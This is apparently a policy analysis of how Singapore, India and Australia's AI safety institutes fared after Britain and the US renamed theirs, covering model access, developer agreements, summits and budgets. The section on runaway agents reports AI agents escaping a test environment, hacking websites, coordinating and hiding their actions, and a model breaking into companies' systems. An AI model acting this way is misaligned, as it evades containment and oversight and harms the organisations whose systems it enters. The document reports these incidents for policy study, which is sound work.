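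The reason, Politico reported in late September, was that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

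Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited that test when he told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had access to some of the world's most capable models. This is consistent with the policy if the Americans reviewed Astra first and then let Britain have it. In that case, the policy delayed British access to Astra and prevented access to another model, at least for a time.

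Within three weeks, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the reversal and credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles.

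Narayan was cautious about how long it might last, saying in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has the world's best-funded institute, years of work with the main developers and a close intelligence alliance with the United States, but its ministers still had to lobby for something the institute had previously arranged with the companies.

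The British reversal has not settled Conner's question for other countries. He published his article the day after Narayan's announcement, and the reports of the reversal mention only Britain. Singapore, India and Australia do not seem to have received a comparable promise by early December. Other governments had asked for a say in the rules months earlier. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having "something that gets imposed".

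Australia has an indirect interest in Britain's access because of the memorandum between their institutes. While UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, it had no test results for it to share with the Australian institute. Now that UK AISI can test new models again, Australia might learn something about them before release, if both the developer and UK AISI are willing to share it.

### What the developers have promised

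All three countries have also dealt with the developers directly. Australia made the first agreement on 1 April 2026, when its industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed a memorandum with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text. Anthropic agreed to "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's safety and security bodies, including the AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of new abilities and risks. Most of the other clauses concern productivity, energy, data centres, start-ups and the use of AI in government.

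The memorandum does not promise access before release, and it states that it has no legal effect. In its own announcement, Anthropic went further and promised to share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. An Australian official could reasonably hold the company to those promises in a meeting, but they are not in the document that Ayres signed. The agreement also did not protect Australia ten weeks later, because Anthropic could not keep a promise that an American export control forbade.

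Singapore has made more agreements than Australia, though some are mainly about business. In May 2026 MDDI signed a memorandum with OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry. The agreement covers applied research, training and wider access to AI for citizens and companies, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. A partnership with Google that month has similar aims and also seeks a "secure and trusted ecosystem", according to EDB's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*. Neither announcement lists testing unreleased models as an aim.

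The agreement between IMDA and Microsoft is closer to the institute's work. They signed it on 12 June, the day Anthropic received its directive. They will study AI agents together and develop methods for testing models, including how safely the models work in different languages. TechNode Global reports that the Singapore AI Safety Institute will join them in exploring a framework for "trusted access to frontier AI models".

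That framework could give the institute what it most lacks, but the partners have so far promised only to explore it, and Microsoft may be the wrong company to ask. IMDA acknowledged in The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that Microsoft is not a leading developer of frontier models in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Microsoft has its own model and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's released models through its cloud service, but this does not give it the right to show anyone their unreleased ones.

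MDDI's memorandum with Anthropic, which does build frontier models, was announced on 14 October. Anthropic pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security, and the agreement also covers training and responsible adoption. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the company, said that nobody really knows what a new model can do when Anthropic trains it, and that working with safety institutes helps to find out.

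Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the agreement gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. Singaporean organisations can apply, like any others, to a programme that lets them use the latest released models to test their own cyber security. Sellitto also promised that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. The government has no early access even though Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's major investors and led a US$30 billion funding round in February.

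Neither the Australian nor the Singaporean institute appears to have published any test results from these agreements. This is unsurprising for Singapore, because its agreement with Anthropic was less than two months old in early December. Australia's had been in place for eight months, but its institute was still being set up for much of that time.

India's AI safety institute has no known agreement with a frontier developer, but CERT-In, the country's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos by November. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* also reported this. CERT-In is using the model to look for software flaws, and it is keeping the experiments small and controlled because it does not want to send sensitive government data to a company's servers. This caution is understandable, since CERT-In had recently disclosed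 that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data. The Indian Express reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

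## How much of the change came from London and Washington?

If the 2025 shift was the main cause of change in Singapore, India and Australia, each institute should have dropped "safety" from its name, narrowed its remit, lost American partners and done more work on cyber-attacks. These changes should have come after the British or American decision. They should also have appeared in other mid-sized members of the network, which faced the same two decisions. Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and Kenya are reasonable comparisons.

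This test covers only eight countries, and nobody can observe what they would have done if Britain and the United States had not changed their institutes. It can still rule out some explanations. The 2025 changes did not cause anything that began in 2024, and a change that only one country made probably has a local cause.

### Five other members

Japan has made the largest change. Its AI Safety Institute kept its name, but in July 2026 the cabinet approved a revised national AI plan that calls for substantially expanding what the institute can do, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. A draft of the plan tasked the institute with testing models' cyber abilities and seeking access to the newest models through developers and foreign governments (아시아투데이's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*). The government intends to use the test results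 to press makers of IT products to fix their software faster.

South Korea's institute also kept its name, and on 17 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The two will share methods for testing AI in high-risk fields and work on tests that suit Korean language and society. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, describes this as OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. The memorandum could also help the government apply its AI law, which places transparency duties on developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, because officials need the developers' cooperation to check that number. No model was subject to the duties when the institute signed.

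The Korean institute has very few people to do this work. The business daily 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counted six staff who evaluate models, compared with 34 in the United States. (Its figure for Britain, 200, is well above the "more than 100" technical staff that UK AISI advertises, so the newspaper may have counted different kinds of staff.)

Canada and France do not seem to have announced a new name, remit or budget for their institutes. Canada renewed its partnership with Britain in October 2026. Kenya wrote tasks for the network's third joint exercise, but it has published too little about its institute for outsiders to tell whether it has changed.

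### Names, remits, partners and cyber work

The prediction that other institutes would follow Britain and the United States in dropping "safety" from their names was wrong. Singapore, Japan and South Korea all kept the word, though this is weak evidence because they may just have wanted to avoid the effort of renaming. India chose its name two weeks before the British announcement, so it was not responding to it. Australia is the best test, because it is a close ally of both countries and named its institute after both had dropped the word. It still chose "safety" in November 2025. Outside those two countries, the word disappeared only from the name of the network of institutes, to which both belong.

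The governments that kept the word "safety" use it for different things. In India it mostly covers bias, deepfakes and languages. In Japan it now covers hacking, which Britain would call security. The name is therefore a poor guide to what an institute does. It seems to depend on the government's political message, as the contrast between Australia's ministers and Howard Lutnick suggests.

Remits did not generally narrow either. India's grew slightly, Japan's grew considerably, and Australia gave its new institute a broader remit than some researchers wanted. Singapore comes closest to the prediction, because its institute narrowed the main description of its work after the British and American institutes were renamed. But it turned towards languages and AI agents, whereas the British institute had turned towards crime and national security. South Korea has also included Korean-language testing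 in its agreement with OpenAI. Governments whose citizens use AI in languages other than English have their own reason to test it in those languages.

The prediction about American partners is more accurate. When the American institute stayed out of the network's exercise in July 2025, all the other members lost a testing partner at the same time, regardless of their own governments' policies, so domestic politics in Singapore or Australia cannot explain the loss. However, the American withdrawal began before Lutnick created CAISI, so the change of president in January is a better explanation than the reorganisation in June.

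The loss was also confined to the institutes. On 15 November 2026 Australia, India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Britain were among ten countries that signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to The Sentinel's *India and Australia Join US-Led Pact to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Two American companies also signed agreements, OpenAI with the South Korean institute and Anthropic with the Australian and Singaporean governments. The companies may have filled a gap that CAISI left, but they were also looking for customers in these countries and might have signed anyway.

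Cyber work did increase, as predicted, but mostly in 2026. If Britain's new emphasis on security had prompted the increase, it should have begun in 2025. The network ran hacking tests under British leadership in July 2025, which is some evidence of influence, but its previous exercise had already included cyber tests, and the members presented that exercise days before the British renaming. India's "war room" and Japan's new plan both date from July 2026, some 17 months after the renaming and three months after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview.

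### The Paris summit

Attitudes to AI risk were already changing when Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name. Nine months earlier, ministers in Seoul had agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Britain, the United States, Singapore, India, Australia and all five comparison countries among the signatories.

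The next summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one the AI Safety Summit. Its final text, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, lists six priorities. The first is access to AI, and others concern innovation, jobs and the environment. The second lists seven qualities that AI should have, including "safe" and "secure".

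The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, went further in his speech, warning that regulation could hold AI back and that AI would bring no new industrial revolution if governments stopped its developers from taking risks (Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration and did not immediately give a reason. Britain also declined, and the prime minister's spokesperson said it would sign only what was in the national interest (CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*).

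The British renaming came three days after the summit, so it cannot have caused the change of tone there. Both probably reflected governments' wish to benefit from AI before their competitors did. Countries that disagreed about the summit text shared this wish. France and India signed it and talked about access and investment, while the United States refused to sign and talked about winning.

India continued in the same direction when it hosted the following summit in February 2026. Rai's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* contrasts earlier summits' focus on safety and frontier risks with India's wider concern for development and inclusion. At a side event, the co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, complained that the word "safety" "keeps missing from the title" of these meetings (Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in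 New Delhi* (2026)).

The Paris summit seems to have affected the summit series more than the institutes. India had designed its institute before the meeting. Singapore and Australia still pursued AI safety afterwards. Singapore assembled the researchers behind the Singapore Consensus ten weeks after the summit, and Australia later founded an institute whose remit includes frontier models.

### Growth, staff and money

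All three governments wanted economic growth from AI well before 2025, although Australia took longer to set strict rules aside. This preference explains why Singapore invested so much in helping companies test their products. It also helps explain why none of the three institutes began as a well-funded laboratory for studying weapons or loss of control.

South Korea followed the same pattern without renaming its institute. For 2027, its science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, about 224 times the less than 30 billion won planned for safety and trust, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because data centres cost far more than researchers. Still, the Korean institute has only six evaluators, even though it has "safety" in its name, belongs to the network and has an agreement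 with OpenAI.

A shortage of staff and money explains the limited work on frontier risk in Singapore, India and Australia better than either renaming does. A handful of testers can check a chatbot's answers in Korean or Telugu, but they cannot easily run the more demanding tests for frontier risk. All three governments wanted growth from AI and gave their institutes small budgets, but that preference need not lead to a small budget, since Britain shared it and funded its institute generously.

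The 2025 shift could still have made the shortage worse by discouraging officials from asking for more money for frontier research, though such decisions rarely leave a public record. Australia's decision to fund a new institute after the US had changed its own gives some reason to doubt that this mattered much.

### Mythos and the runaway agents

Claude Mythos Preview gave governments a more immediate reason to worry about frontier models, because their banks and ministries ran software with the kind of flaws it could find. Japan adopted its first AI plan in December 2025 and released a draft revision only six months later, with the greater risk of cyber-attacks from models such as Mythos in mind (WAM's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026)). The Indian government's cyber agencies sought access to the model.

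Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Mythos also forced the White House to move from aggressive deregulation to a more cautious policy. If he is right, the US had partly reversed its 2025 attitude within a year, and by then it and the smaller countries were reacting to the same model.

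Japan assigned the resulting work to its safety institute, India gave it to CERT-In, and Singapore's IMDA set up its own taskforce. The difference probably comes from what each country already had. Japan's institute dates from February 2024, whereas India's had no director to take on the job.

In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Ferren cites a report that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. India asked the United States to protect it from "abrupt AI technology cutoffs", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), and Japan warned in its revised plan against depending too much on any one country or company. The 2025 reorganisation had produced no comparable reaction, because allies could ignore a new name and a colder tone more easily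 than the loss of a tool their security agencies were using.

A series of break-ins by AI agents followed. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and hacked the software site Hugging Face. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that they worked together, left notes for one another and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI later confirmed that software built on its models had targeted another website before Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Meta reported a similar case.

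These cases weakened an old objection to studying loss of control, that most of the evidence came from contrived tests such as Apollo Research's share trader. In July 2026, real organisations had agents inside their systems that nobody had sent there. The agents came from tests, and their developers could not keep them contained. Because these were tests, and some of the agents had unusually weak safeguards, the incidents don't show how often a released product would do the same.

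### The leaders' statement of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories included Lawrence Wong of Singapore and Anthony Albanese of Australia, who had learned only days earlier of OpenAI's break-in to a Medicare website. The text warns of "serious risks to safety and security". It mentions AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, and warnings from scientists and executives that AI development might outpace governments' ability to manage it.

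The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to carry it out. They asked governments to agree on common standards, report serious incidents to one another, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

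None of this is binding. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement does not create the institution, set the thresholds or require anyone to test a model. Nine days before the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI and xAI supported him. CNA reports that critics suspected the companies of trying to limit competition, or of wanting an excuse to cut spending before going public. The critics may be right about the companies' motives, but the break-ins did happen.

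The statement is good evidence that attention to frontier risk returned for reasons unrelated to either renaming. It cites events of 2026 and calls for stronger oversight, 19 months after Britain renamed its institute and 15 months after the United States replaced its own. Neither country signed it. Wong explained that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. His minister Josephine Teo added that practical work had to support this cooperation, and mentioned Singapore's institute.

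Canada, Kenya and the European Commission also signed, so half of the network's ten members supported the statement at its launch. Japan, South Korea and France did not sign. Japan was expanding its institute at the time, so a member's absence does not prove a lack of interest.

France organised a second declaration, the Paris call of 9 November. Its first signatories were the governments of Canada, France and four other countries, along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised a common framework for testing frontier models, with particular attention to cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and said that the renamed network could help make results comparable (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). This returned loss of control to an international text, though Singapore, India and Australia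 were not among the first signatories.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting and offered UK AISI's expertise, while Japan's Sanae Takaichi defended countries' right to supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi called for closer cooperation but did not sign.

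### India's position

India did not sign the September statement either (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). It had recognised severe risks from frontier AI at Seoul in 2024, and its officials have not withdrawn that view. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that AI governance should preserve human oversight and prevent misuse. He also described India's policy as inclusive growth "without stifling innovation", and said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governance (Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)).

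Much of the September statement fits this position. Singh wanted the discussion to take place at the United Nations, and the signatories proposed an institution there and asked for expertise to reach every region. Ayush reported that in October Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission objected to the United States and China making the rules alone and said India and other countries should take part. India does not seem to have explained publicly why it did not sign the September statement, which the United States and China had not signed either.

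Closeness to Washington is a possible reason, because India had agreed in February to favour growth over restriction in its AI partnership with the United States. But Singapore and Australia signed both the September statement and the American-led supply-chain declaration in November, so friendship with the United States did not prevent a country from signing both. India's preference for putting development first, which predates the 2025 shift, is a likelier explanation.

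### Gains and losses by country

The table compares the support available to each country at the start of 2025 and in early December 2026. It includes support that went to other national agencies. "Strong" evidence means published work or official documents, "moderate" means press reports or a signed promise with no visible result yet, and "weak" means little public information either way.

| Kind of support | Singapore | India | Australia |
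|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Unknown (weak) | Gained, by its cyber agency only (moderate) | Lost, two weeks after its security agencies gained it (moderate) |
| Test methods and software | Kept (strong) | Kept, because the software is public (strong) | Gained, through the memorandum with Britain (moderate) |
| Joint exercises | Kept, without the Americans (strong) | Unknown, with no sign that it has taken part (weak) | Kept (moderate) |
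| Shared information | Unknown (weak) | Unknown (weak) | Gained, through the memorandum with Britain (moderate) |
| Political backing for work on frontier risk | Gained (strong) | Unknown (weak) | Gained (strong) |

The network has published no joint exercises since July 2025, so saying they were "kept" is an overstatement. The clearest loss that began in 2025 is the Americans' absence, and even that started before Lutnick's decision. The changes in model access came from Anthropic's offers and the American restrictions of 2026.

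Two of Australia's gains came from the renamed British institute. Britain might have offered the same help under the institute's old name, as it had signed a similar memorandum with Singapore before the renaming.

Political backing has the most complicated history. Singapore and Australia lost some of it when the two larger institutes and the network changed, but in 2026 they gained a different kind of backing from Norway, Finland, Canada and their own prime ministers. More help from CAISI would have made little difference to most of these entries for India so far, because India's institute had not yet hired the people who would use it.
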